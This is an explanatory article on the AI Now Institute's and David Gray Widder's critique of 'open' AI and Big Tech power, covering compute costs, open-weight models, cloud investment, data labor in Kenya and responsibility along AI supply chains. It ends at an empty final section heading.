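# David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and the AI Now critique of who holds power in AI

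## Who the authors are and what they mean by political economy

The political economy of artificial intelligence is the study of who owns, pays for, works on and profits from AI, and of the power this gives them. David Gray Widder, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, works in this field, as do Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization in New York. The three wrote a paper on "open" AI, meaning AI whose makers have released at least one part for others to inspect, reuse or build on. They argue that openness does not by itself reduce the power of the largest technology companies, "Big Tech", over AI.

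### The authors and the institute

Widder earned his doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University with a dissertation titled "Ethics down the AI supply chain: playing with power". He was a postdoctoral fellow at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative from 2023 to 2025 and became an assistant professor at the University of Texas at Austin in December 2025, according to its School of Information's *The iSchool Welcomes Prof. David Gray Widder* (2025). The school's *David Widder* profile also lists research at Intel Labs, Microsoft Research and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so he has first-hand knowledge of some of the organizations he writes about.

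Whittaker came to the subject from industry. She founded Google's Open Research group, as noted in a CNBC report excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Silicon Valley Is Stumped*. In 2017 she and Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, founded AI Now. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, notes in its entry on the institute that Whittaker is now president of Signal, the encrypted messaging app. She remains AI Now's chief advisor. West and Amba Kak run the institute as co-executive directors.

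The AI Now Institute did not list Widder among its staff, fellows or advisors in late 2026. Apart from the joint paper, his closest link to the institute is Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who has written with him and who appears as faculty advisor on an older AI Now team list. "The AI Now critique" is therefore a fair name for the argument, as long as it isn't taken to mean that Widder is an employee.

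AI Now began at New York University, which celebrated the institute's launch on November 15, 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* described a center for studying AI's social implications in fields such as healthcare and law. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, invited AI Now's leaders to advise it on AI. Since mid-2022 AI Now has operated independently with money from foundations, and it refuses corporate donations. It does policy advocacy as well as research, and its stated method includes finding moments when policy can change and building coalitions to use them. That is a reason to read its accounts of the technology industry as those of a party to the dispute, though refusing corporate donations removes the most obvious conflict of interest.

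Much of the AI Now Institute's recent work has been public campaigning. In 2025 it helped organize the "People's AI Action Plan", which more than 90 organizations, including labor unions and environmental justice groups, launched in opposition to the Trump administration's AI plan. Katie Wells, a senior fellow at the institute, testified to a House subcommittee on workforce protections in June 2026. West has testified to the Senate Banking Committee (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*), and she discussed AI regulation on C-SPAN on October 8, 2026.

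The largest of these efforts was the People's AI Assembly, which AI Now and the media organization More Perfect Union held in New York on October 19, 2026. The speakers included Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, and the writers Arundhati Roy, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein, according to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said there that he would urge New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to sign a bill widening the state's moratorium on data center projects and writing it into law, according to Yildirim's *Zohran Mamdani Backs Major Expansion of New York's Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Hochul had already imposed the moratorium, the first of its kind in any state, by executive order. In Democracy Now!'s *When the Bubble Bursts* (2026), Klein said that opposition to AI is "really a resistance to oligarch power". Her description is close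 to the institute's present emphasis, though few people at a technical conference on AI ethics would put it that way.

### One paper in two versions

Widder, Whittaker and West are known to have written only one paper together. *Open (For Business)*, a working paper dated August 16, 2023, sets out their argument at length. They posted it two days later on SSRN, a site for research that journals have not yet published. Nature published a revised version in November 2024 as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Widder's list of selected publications includes no other work with Whittaker or West.

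The abstracts of the two versions differ mainly in emphasis. In 2023 the authors gave considerable space to the history of open source software and to OpenAI, whose retreat from openness they treated as a case study. The Nature abstract omits the company and puts the policy fight first. The authors write that powerful actors try to shape the rules by either promoting "open" AI as good for innovation and democracy or attacking it as a danger to safety. In both versions they conclude that openness alone leaves the concentration of power unchanged.

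Nature ran the piece as a Perspective, a format for argument and synthesis. The working paper also contains no experiment or new dataset. Its authors draw on company documents, earnings calls, press investigations and earlier scholarship, so a critic has to ask whether they read that record correctly and whether it is still accurate.

### Political economy and the repair of bias

Until the late nineteenth century, "political economy" was the name for economics. Scholars now mostly use it for work that studies markets and power together. Widder, Whittaker and West use the phrase in their subtitle without defining it, but their method makes the meaning fairly clear. They list what a large AI system requires (development software, computing, data, labor and trained models) and ask who controls each item. They then ask who makes each argument in the debate over regulation and what that party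 stands to gain.

A good deal of AI ethics research starts somewhere else, with a flaw inside the system. Suppose an employer buys a model that scores job applications, and that the seller built it from records of past hires. A researcher who looks for bias would take the applicants who were in fact qualified and calculate, for each group,

false rejection rate = qualified applicants the model rejects ÷ all qualified applicants.

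Say the rate is 10 percent for men and 20 percent for women. The model's mistakes then disproportionately harm women, so the researcher tries to make the two rates match, perhaps by rebalancing the records or adjusting the score an applicant needs.

Someone working in political economy would ask who owns the model and what the owner earns from it. They would also ask whether an applicant can refuse the scoring and still be considered, whether the recruiter can overrule the score, and whether the engineers could have declined to build the model. Every one of these questions can have a bad answer even when both rates are 10 percent. The working paper distinguishes between the "user" of an AI system and the people such systems are "used on". Here the employer is the user, and the applicant bears the consequences but has no say over the purchase. West and Kak turned the same distinction into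 a slogan in the AI Now Institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*, where they described the administration's plan as advancing AI "used on us, not by us".

The example also shows that changing a model's owner doesn't by itself make the model fair. A workers' cooperative could own the hiring model, run it by majority vote and still reject qualified women at twice the rate of men. A woman whom the model wrongly rejects this month probably has more to gain from a repair to the model than from an antitrust case. The two approaches address different problems, and a researcher can pursue both, as AI Now did. Its early self-description, which survives in LittleSis' *AI Now Institute* entry, lists four research areas: rights and liberties, labor and automation, bias and inclusion, and safety and critical infrastructure. Today the institute describes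 its targets as commercial surveillance, the consolidation of power in very few companies and a lack of public accountability, and the summary no longer mentions bias. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* instead examines how large firms lock in customers, bend the law and tie their fortunes to national industrial strategy, so that they keep their position whether or not AI pays off.

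The approaches differ most in their priorities. Widder argues that most research into "fairer" AI will achieve little unless engineers gain the power to act on it or regulation restrains the companies. He bases this claim about what happens inside firms on interviews with software engineers, and it may hold for only some firms. It does not imply that the fairness measurements are wrong.

### Widder's place in the scholarship

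Widder describes his contribution to AI ethics as two lines of work. One concerns what counts as knowledge in AI, and whose knowledge counts. "What is a 'bug'?", written with Claire Le Goues, fits here because it deals with subjectivity and power in decisions about what counts as a software defect. So does his paper with Suchman, which has "critical technical practice" in its title. The AI researcher Philip Agre coined that term in the 1990s for technical work whose practitioners also examine the assumptions of their own field, which is roughly what people mean by critical computing.

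His other line of research concerns corporate power and the major funders of AI. It includes the joint paper and a study of more than 7,000 US military grant solicitations, in which he examines what the armed forces want from AI and how academics come to work toward it. In August 2025, Widder (2025) also posted early results on where the big cloud companies invest, and found that about half of their investments go abroad.

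Widder's work on open source combines these lines of research. As a doctoral student he studied developers of deepfake software, which produces fake but realistic images and video of real people. In an interview for the Open Source Initiative's *Building creative restrictions to curb AI abuse*, he disputed the ideas, common among developers, that technology is neutral and that its spread is inevitable. Anyone who accepts either idea has little reason to ask who decided to build a tool or who paid for it.

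The 2023 paper has older roots as well, and its authors name them:

- Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, on how open source software interacts with commerce.
- Seda Gürses, Jennifer Cobbe, Jatinder Singh and Michael Veale, on AI and the computing infrastructure beneath it.
- Gabriella Coleman, Chris Kelty and Dawn Nafus, on communities of open source developers.
- Irene Solaiman and Pablo Chavez, who reject the idea that a system is simply open or closed.

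Some of this work is by the authors or their collaborators. The computer science bibliography dblp lists two papers from 2022 that Widder wrote with Nafus, including the deepfake study. The authors also cite Whittaker's earlier essay on corporate capture, in which a company gains enough influence over a project, field or debate to turn it to the company's ends.

### The technical terms

Programmers write software as source code, text that people can read, and many companies keep that text secret. Open source software comes with a license that lets anyone read, use, change and share the code. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit founded in 1998, maintains the standard definition of open source, which also forbids licenses that discriminate among users.

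Code is only part of an AI system. A model's behavior depends largely on its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. In rough outline, the computer has a language model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this across the whole dataset. Widder and colleagues put the training data of the largest openly available models of 2023 at around a trillion tokens.

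Running a model, or inference, means giving it new input and computing an output while the weights stay fixed. Every answer uses computing power, so the cost of running a model rises the more people use it, whereas the initial training happens once. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model to a particular task. It starts from weights that someone else has already paid for and usually takes far less data and hardware than the initial training.

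Compute means the chips, data centers and software needed to train and run AI models. The chips are usually graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were first developed for video games and perform many calculations at once. Few organizations own enough of them, and most rent from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. As sellers of rented computing, these three companies are called Big Cloud.

In a more realistic version of the hiring example, a startup downloads weights that Meta has published, fine-tunes them on an employer's records using machines rented from Amazon, and sells the employer the scores. This is an AI supply chain, the sequence of people and firms whose data, code, models and services make up an AI product. It makes it harder to say who owns the model, because Meta, Amazon, the startup and the employer each control a piece. It is also harder to assign blame, because the startup didn't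 choose Meta's training data and Meta doesn't know who the applicants are. Widder (2023) states his view of the result in the title of his paper, *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability*.

The word "open" can describe very different AI releases. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. Meta called it open source, but disclosed little about the training data and wrote its own license, and the Open Source Initiative said the model was not open source. The nonprofit EleutherAI released GPT-Neo with its weights, a standard open source license, details of its training and a public dataset. Widder and colleagues judge such releases by transparency (whether outsiders can examine the system), reusability (whether they may use it) and extensibility (whether they can build on it). Critics call it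 openwashing when a company describes a system as open but lets outsiders inspect or freely reuse little of it.

The authors count both kinds of release as "open" AI, including even claims of openness they consider borderline dishonest, because those claims also influence lawmakers. This exposes their argument to an objection. If Llama 2 fails to loosen Big Tech's hold, a defender of open source can reply that Llama 2 was never open. But the authors' claim also covers systems like GPT-Neo, for which that reply does not work.

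## Compute concentration and the limits of open AI

GPT-Neo's makers held back almost nothing, so secrecy can't explain why its release left the largest companies where they were. Widder and colleagues point instead to the cost of everything a developer needs besides the released files. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to build a large AI system and offer it to the public needs development frameworks, compute, data, labor and trained models.
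2. Even the most generous release provides only some of these.
3. A few large companies own or control most of the rest.
4. Therefore releasing AI systems does not, by itself, spread power over AI.

The words "by itself" limit the conclusion considerably. The authors call maximal openness necessary for a level playing field, but not sufficient. They take no position on whether openness is good overall, though they add in a footnote that more than one of them doubts AI can ever be democratized. Few defenders of open source would dispute a claim this guarded. Elsewhere the authors go further, writing that "open" AI poses no significant challenge to concentration in the technology industry, and that relying on it in isolation could make things far worse. Those claims depend on how hard the missing resources are to get, which can change from year to year.

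### What a release makes possible

Widder and Whittaker credit openness with real benefits, including transparency, but Llama 2 and GPT-Neo provide them to very different degrees. A researcher who suspects that GPT-Neo has memorized a passage can search for it in the Pile, the public dataset of 22 smaller collections on which EleutherAI trained the model. With Llama 2, the researcher can only prompt the model and guess. Even full documentation can't tell anyone how a large model will behave in a particular setting, and it only helps if someone reads it. OpenSSL, the open source encryption software used by two-thirds of websites, contained a serious flaw called Heartbleed that went unnoticed partly because the project received only about $2,000 a year in donations.

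Reusing an AI model takes both permission and computing power. EleutherAI used the MIT license, which allows almost any use, and Meta's more restrictive license still lets businesses adapt Llama 2 and sell the result. Under either license, users must pay for the computers they need.

The two releases are most alike in extensibility, since a developer can fine-tune either one. But fine-tuning doesn't change most of the original developer's decisions, such as which data to include and what to filter out. The paper compares fine-tuned products to "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech".

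Llama 2, the less open model, was also much stronger than GPT-Neo. Its largest version had 70 billion weights, compared with 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo's, and SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. Developers still seem to face this trade-off. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, separates open-weight families such as Llama, Qwen and Kimi from open source ones that include the training data and code, such as Pythia, OLMo and Marin. Mozilla's staff checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

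### Who holds the other resources

Development frameworks, the libraries of ready-made code for building and training models, are almost fully open. The two main ones, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are open source, although Meta and Google created them and were still funding them in 2023. But to get the most out of their chips, most developers at the time trained their models with CUDA, which belongs to Nvidia and works only on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI had published an open source alternative, Triton, but it also ran only on Nvidia's chips, so developers who used it still had to buy or rent them.

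The argument centers on compute. Widder, Whittaker and West draw on *Computational Power and AI*, an AI Now report by Jai Vipra and West, and stress that the expense continues after training. They cite an estimate that running ChatGPT used more computing each week than the whole of GPT-4's training. This is weak evidence, and they call it an "armchair estimate", because cloud companies and their customers keep the real figures in confidential contracts. Sam Altman's testimony to Congress in 2023 is firmer evidence. He said OpenAI was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products, the better".

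Training data is less open than it looks. Anyone can download the Pile or Common Crawl, a huge collection of scraped web pages, but both need preparation before use. Meta mixed seven datasets in varying proportions for the first LLaMA. BigScience, an international research collaboration, combined 498 for its BLOOM model and filtered out spam and other noise partly by hand. Much of this preparation is low-paid human work, which companies seldom disclose.

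The model is the one resource that a release does provide. The paper identifies the computing resources behind several "open" models of 2023. The developers of Falcon and Stable Diffusion trained them on Amazon's cloud, and MosaicML's models had ties to Microsoft's. The exception was BLOOM, which BigScience trained on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, but afterwards ran on Amazon's cloud.

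The list shows that open developers rent from Big Cloud, but not that Big Cloud controls them, since many businesses rent their premises without being controlled by the landlord. Showing control would require explaining how a cloud company uses the relationship to influence developers.

### Big Cloud as an investor

Widder later supplied part of that account with Nathan Kim, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan. In *‘Big Cloud’ is Building Power via Pervasive Investments*, Kim and Widder (2025) used Crunchbase, a database that compiles investment records from many sources, to compare the investments of Amazon, Google and Microsoft with those of Apple, Meta, Nvidia and Tesla. The three cloud companies often invested through accelerators, programs that give groups of very young startups money, contacts, office space and credits for free computing on the sponsor's cloud. Accelerators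 accounted for 52.9 percent of Google's investments, 59.7 percent of Microsoft's and 25.6 percent of Amazon's. None of the other four companies ran accelerators on that scale.

The credits matter to the compute argument because they can tie a startup to one company's cloud. Amazon offers AI startups $300,000 in credits, three times what it offers other startups. A founder builds the product on Amazon's machines while they are free. When the credits run out, leaving means paying fees to move the data elsewhere, and perhaps breaking a contract that requires a minimum spend. A startup with only one backer also has less power to refuse that backer's terms. Kim and Widder also found that each cloud company was the only investor in 53 to 57 percent of its deals, compared with an average of 34 percent for the other four.

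Other researchers have found a similar pattern in different records. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, found that accelerators and similar programs made up 42 percent of the three companies' deals in the PitchBook database from 2011 to 2024. That is lower than Kim and Widder's figures for Google and Microsoft, but CSET combined the three companies and included outright acquisitions. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) reports that 57.8 percent of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024 came through Google for Startups alone.

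The practice is well documented, but its effect is less certain because these figures count deals, many of which are small. Some of Google's support comes as grants that give it no voting shares. The comparison of sole investors is also a little unfair, since accelerators often reach startups before anyone else has invested, and Apple and the others run few accelerators or none. To demonstrate lock-in, a researcher would have to follow startups after their credits expired and see how many switched providers. Most of these startups were also not AI companies. CSET found that AI companies made up 25 to 30 percent of each portfolio over the whole period, although they have accounted for half of Microsoft's and Amazon's investments since 2023.

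### Replies from supporters of openness

Within a month of the working paper, two allies at the European think tank Open Future, Zuzanna Warso and Paul Keller, replied with *Open Source, AI and the Paradox of Open* (2023). They accepted nearly all of the working paper's diagnosis but disagreed with it about what to do next. Since 2020 they had been writing about what they call the paradox of open, that openness can both challenge and enable the concentration of power. They argue that any alternative to Big Tech's AI must still be open, so the sensible response is to supply what open developers lack.

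They ask for public compute and data commons. After a conversation with them, Open Future repeated both proposals in *AI and the Commons* (2024) and described transparency as a precondition for dealing with inequality. In Europe, public compute would mean EU money for machines that open source researchers could use. Data commons are shared collections whose contributors set rules for their use. A commons could require companies that train on it to give something back, unlike a dataset that anyone may take for any purpose.

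The working paper doesn't rule this out, and it also calls for alternatives to corporate infrastructure. But it notes, citing an AI Now report on the National AI Research Resource, a US plan to give researchers computing power, that governments usually provide "public" compute by contracting with the big cloud companies. Such a program would help researchers but also enrich those companies. Whether this objection applies to Open Future's proposal depends on who owns the machines.

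Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) defends open AI more confidently. In 2023, Widder and colleagues had cited Mozilla among those who presented openness as a remedy for concentrated power, and Mozilla still holds that view. Its staff estimate that the best open model now trails the closed leader by three points on a standard index, at 60 percent of the price. They also describe uses for which a rented model would work badly. A Māori broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models under a license that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them, and farmers in East Africa diagnose cassava disease on phones with no signal. In Switzerland, a public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

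The Swiss model is the best of these counterexamples to the compute premise, because no company had to provide the machines or the base model. It may belong with BLOOM among what Widder and colleagues call "scant exceptions", but such exceptions are accumulating. The phone model illustrates that many useful systems are small, whereas Widder and colleagues restricted their argument to large ones.

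### Open-weight models since 2023

Widder and Whittaker wrote that, with few exceptions, only a few large technology companies could create large AI systems and deploy them at scale. Chinese developers have since tested that claim. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind.

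Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. The LessWrong analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The leading developers may also have stronger unreleased models.

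Even a ten-month gap is much smaller than a reader of the 2023 paper would have expected. Open-weight developers have kept pace with the leaders but have not caught up, and the gap has not closed steadily. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

The effect of this on concentration is harder to judge. Moonshot is not part of Big Cloud, so power over AI has spread to at least some new companies. But the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, comes from Amazon, which also sells the computing most Ergo users will need. Artzi (2026) notes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of closed models. If they are right, the open models have been "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed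 camp", and their developers depend on the leaders even while undercutting them. Artzi also suspects that Chinese industrial policy helps to pay for the open models. If so, their supply depends on the government's continued interest.

### Falling prices and better algorithms

Prices have fallen even faster than the gap. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. At that rate, the cost falls to about a thirteenth of its original level in a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a test of PhD-level science on which OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did as well for about four hundredths of a cent.

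This weakens the claim that the cost of inference keeps large models out of most people's reach. But the figure concerns the price of using a model, and both models in Roodman and Bye's example are closed and come from one company. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models threaten the leading companies less than they seem to, because those companies' own models are getting cheaper too.

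The cost of staying at the frontier has gone up. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion to build and equip. Competing for the best model therefore takes far more capital than it did in 2023, though businesses satisfied with last year's capability have more suppliers and lower prices than ever. How much market power the leaders keep depends on how many customers will pay for the best models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive tasks, and argues that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability.

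In her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker argued that modern AI's advances came mainly from concentrated data and compute. If so, whoever owned the most of both would stay ahead. Kaplan (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, gives a different account of recent years in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that algorithmic progress, which means getting a better model from the same amount of computing, has dominated the growth in capabilities. Most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically overestimated the amount. Kaplan's work makes it hard to dismiss the importance of either algorithms or scale, since he also led the 2020 paper on scaling laws that Widder and colleagues cite for the view that bigger models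 perform better.

Whittaker's claim may have been right about the earlier period she was writing about, but it does not fit the present well. Still, researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips, and Kaplan himself calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The compute premise still holds in a changed form, in which money buys discoveries as well as larger training runs. But a discovery is easier to copy than a data center. Once a method appears in a paper, or an engineer takes it to a new job, a rival with fewer chips can use it, which may partly explain why open-weight developers stay within months of the leaders.

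### What a university can do with a downloaded model

A university can download Kimi K3 for free, but to run it, the university has to hold all of the model's weights in the memory of its chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to the investor Tunguz, which take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each. Recent data center chips typically have 192 gigabytes of memory, so the university needs 15 of them, or in practice two servers with eight chips each. Such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars apiece. At an assumed $40,000 each, the 16 chips cost $640,000, not counting servers, networking, electricity and staff.

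Changing the model takes more computing resources. To adjust every weight, the computer must also store a correction for each one and a running record of past corrections, which comes to about 16 bytes per weight under a common method. Training a comparable model from scratch takes even more resources. If it requires 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Kaplan's ceiling, and each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the university's 16 chips would need about 20 years. Finishing in 90 days would require nearly 1,300 chips.

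| Task | Chips needed | Cost of chips at $40,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 16 | $640,000 |
| Adjust all of its weights | 234 | $9.4 million |
| Train a comparable model in 90 days | 1,286 | $51 million |

These figures are rough, and the university could rent instead of buying. Low-rank adaptation is one cheaper way to fine-tune. Researchers freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, so the hardware that runs the model may be nearly enough to adapt it. A department that can't afford that hardware can use a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer GPU trail the frontier by a year or less.

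The university gets a lot for its $640,000. Its doctors can analyze patient records without sending them to an outside company. Its computer scientists can study the model's internal workings and keep one fixed version so that others can repeat their experiments. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, calls open models a "lifeline" for academic research, including his own.

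The university cannot find out which data shaped the model or test how different data would have changed it. It would also struggle to offer the model to the public. In 2023 Stanford researchers fine-tuned LLaMA into Alpaca, a model that could run on a laptop, but they still took down their public chatbot, citing its cost and its false answers. Nobody can take back the copy of Kimi K3 on the university's servers, but the university will get the next version only if Moonshot decides to release it too.

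## Labor: data workers, unpaid contributors and engineers

Developers who release a chatbot's weights seldom describe the human work that went into them. Widder and colleagues count data labeling, rating models' answers, content moderation and engineering as AI labor, and argue that companies also profit from volunteers who improve open source software. These people are in very different positions. A labeler in Nairobi may need the job badly and has no say over the product. A volunteer chose the task and can stop at any time, while an engineer earns a good salary and can sometimes refuse an assignment.

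### How human ratings shape a model

A language model that has only learned to predict the next token can continue a text, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or to avoid abuse. Developers often correct this with reinforcement learning from human feedback:

1. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a worker picks the better one, following the developer's instructions.
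2. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score.
3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them. Training then shifts the language model's weights toward answers that score well, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

A typical reward model puts the chance that a worker prefers answer A to answer B at

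1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If the reward model gives answer A a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1, it predicts about a 73 percent chance that the worker will choose A. If the worker chose B, training narrows the gap between the scores. After many thousands of choices, the reward model can score answers that no worker has read. The judgments and mistakes of a fairly small group of people then affect every conversation with the chatbot, so their working conditions matter to users too. The people who rated answers for Google's Bard chatbot reportedly had minimal training and frenzied deadlines.

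Developers rarely release the ratings or the instructions given to raters, even when they release the weights. Widder and colleagues point out that critics seldom count this as closedness. Their claim that the cost of this work is a barrier to open developers is less convincing. At $2 an hour, 100,000 hours of rating would cost $200,000 in wages, less than a third of the price of the chips needed to run Kimi K3. Contractors charge more than they pay in wages, and specialists such as doctors cost far more, but the cost of low-paid labeling is probably not what keeps small developers out.

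### The workers in Kenya

The working paper's main example is a group of Kenyan workers whom OpenAI hired through Sama, an outsourcing company. In 2023 TIME magazine found that they earned between $1.32 and $2 an hour, as Computer Weekly recounts. They mainly labeled passages, rather than comparing answers, so that OpenAI could train a filter to recognize descriptions of violence, hatred and sexual abuse. The workers had to read such material repeatedly, without meaningful support.

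OpenAI replied in part that the subcontractor had been responsible for pay and mental health. Widder and Wong (2023), in *Thinking Upstream*, compare this to Nike's first response in the 1990s, when photographs showed children sewing its shoes. Nike denied responsibility for the conditions in its suppliers' factories, and accepted it only under public pressure.

The Kenyan workers unionized and petitioned the country's National Assembly to investigate. The main legal test since then has involved Meta, which used Sama to moderate Facebook posts. In June 2023 a Kenyan judge issued an interim ruling that treated Facebook as the moderators' "true employer". Foxglove (2023), a campaign group that supports the moderators, argued that by the same reasoning OpenAI could not use a contractor to avoid responsibility. Meta objected that it was not based in Kenya, but in September 2024 the Court of Appeal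 ruled that the moderators could sue it there, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* counted three ongoing lawsuits against the company in March 2026.

A court can hold a company responsible for its contractor's workers, but the company can still stop sending them work. In late April 2026 the employment court ruled in favor of 187 former moderators, according to an allAfrica summary in Ground News' *Kenya* (2026). The case had not reached trial in February, so the ruling may not settle what Meta owes them. Earlier that month, Sama had announced that it would lay off 1,108 workers in Kenya because Meta had ended a moderation and labeling contract, as Nzomo (2026) reported in *BPO giant Samasource to cut over 1,000 jobs after Meta ends contract*.

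### Volunteers and the charge of exploitation

Open source contributors are often unpaid. In a memo that leaked in 2023, a Google engineer wrote that Meta had gained "an entire planet's worth of free labor" when outsiders began to build on its LLaMA model. Because they were using Meta's architecture, Meta could put their improvements straight into its products. Mark Zuckerberg described a similar advantage on an earnings call that year, saying that outside developers' work is easier to integrate with Meta's systems because so many of them use PyTorch.

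Both remarks help explain why a company would release its tools, but neither shows how much outside work Meta used or what it was worth. The memo's author worked for a competitor and was describing an opportunity. PyTorch is also a poor example of unpaid labor, since three of its four lead contributors worked for Meta and the fourth was a former employee.

Exploitation commonly means taking unfair advantage of someone, which can happen even when that person agrees and benefits, as when a seller charges someone dying of thirst $1,000 for a glass of water. A programmer who fine-tunes LLaMA in the evenings is not in that position. She builds on a model that cost Meta far more to train than she will ever put in. If she publishes her improvement under an open license, she agrees to let companies use it, and she still has it after Meta copies it. Meta may gain far more than she does, but that alone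 doesn't make the exchange unfair to her.

Widder and colleagues write that Amazon was able to "exploit" the work of open source developers when it launched DocumentDB, a rival to the open source database MongoDB, in 2019. MongoDB's leader had complained that cloud companies captured all the value of open source and gave nothing back. But MongoDB was also a for-profit company, and Amazon built DocumentDB to accept MongoDB's commands, which doesn't require copying its code. Volunteers who had tested and improved MongoDB had some reason to feel used, though the main loser was the company itself.

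The charge fits much better when people never agreed to the use. GitHub's Copilot, a programming assistant, reproduced code that programmers had released under the GPL, a license that requires any derivative code to carry the same terms. Copilot's users could break those terms without knowing. Writers and artists had not offered their work at all, but developers scraped it from the web.

Consent is also worth less to people who lack the means to benefit from what they share. Paul Azunre, the founder of Ghana NLP, warned that the "open source" movement promoted by rich technology companies could become a way to exploit African researchers. Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster with its own data license, objects that many Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open source.

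Widder, Whittaker and West's evidence supports a complaint about unequal gains better than one about exploitation. A volunteer and Meta may both benefit from the same improvement, but only Meta can use it to strengthen its hold on a market. If that is the problem, competition law is a more natural remedy than back pay for volunteers.

### How responsibility moves along the supply chain

Engineers have the best chance of changing a product from the inside. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI, including employees of eight companies, academic researchers and open source contributors. All but one were men. The interviewees readily acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always thought dealing with the harm was someone else's job.

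Widder and Nafus trace this to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that programmers can use without knowing how those parts work. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also makes it easy for engineers to treat everything outside their own part as someone else's responsibility.

Suppose a researcher publishes a method for detecting people in video, which he thinks of as a general tool. One interviewee in a similar position compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. An open source developer turns the method into a pretrained model. She didn't invent the method, and she expects whoever deploys the model to check the results. An engineer at a third company adapts the model to a factory's cameras, while a program manager deals with the client. The factory then uses the system to penalize garment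 workers for resting.

The chain is hypothetical, but its last request resembles a real one. A client asked one interviewee's team to track garment workers and called the job "object tracking". When the interviewee watched the training videos, she saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night and realized the software would record their breaks as doing nothing.

Each person's excuse in this chain is partly true. The researcher could not have known about the factory, and it would be unreasonable to blame him as much as its owner. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) sensibly proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, while keeping the organization that uses the system primarily responsible. On that basis, the factory's owner is most to blame, and the engineer who saw the videos has a stronger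 duty to object than the researcher does.

Widder and Nafus also reject the idea that every developer can foresee every use. They recommend that people use the relationships they already have, for example by asking suppliers whether the labelers earned an appropriate wage. But Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues argue in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that AI supply chains lack the modularity of conventional ones. Even a careful engineer may therefore not find the source of a problem within one module. The way engineers divide responsibility may match their jobs more closely than the systems they build.

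### What engineers can do about their concerns

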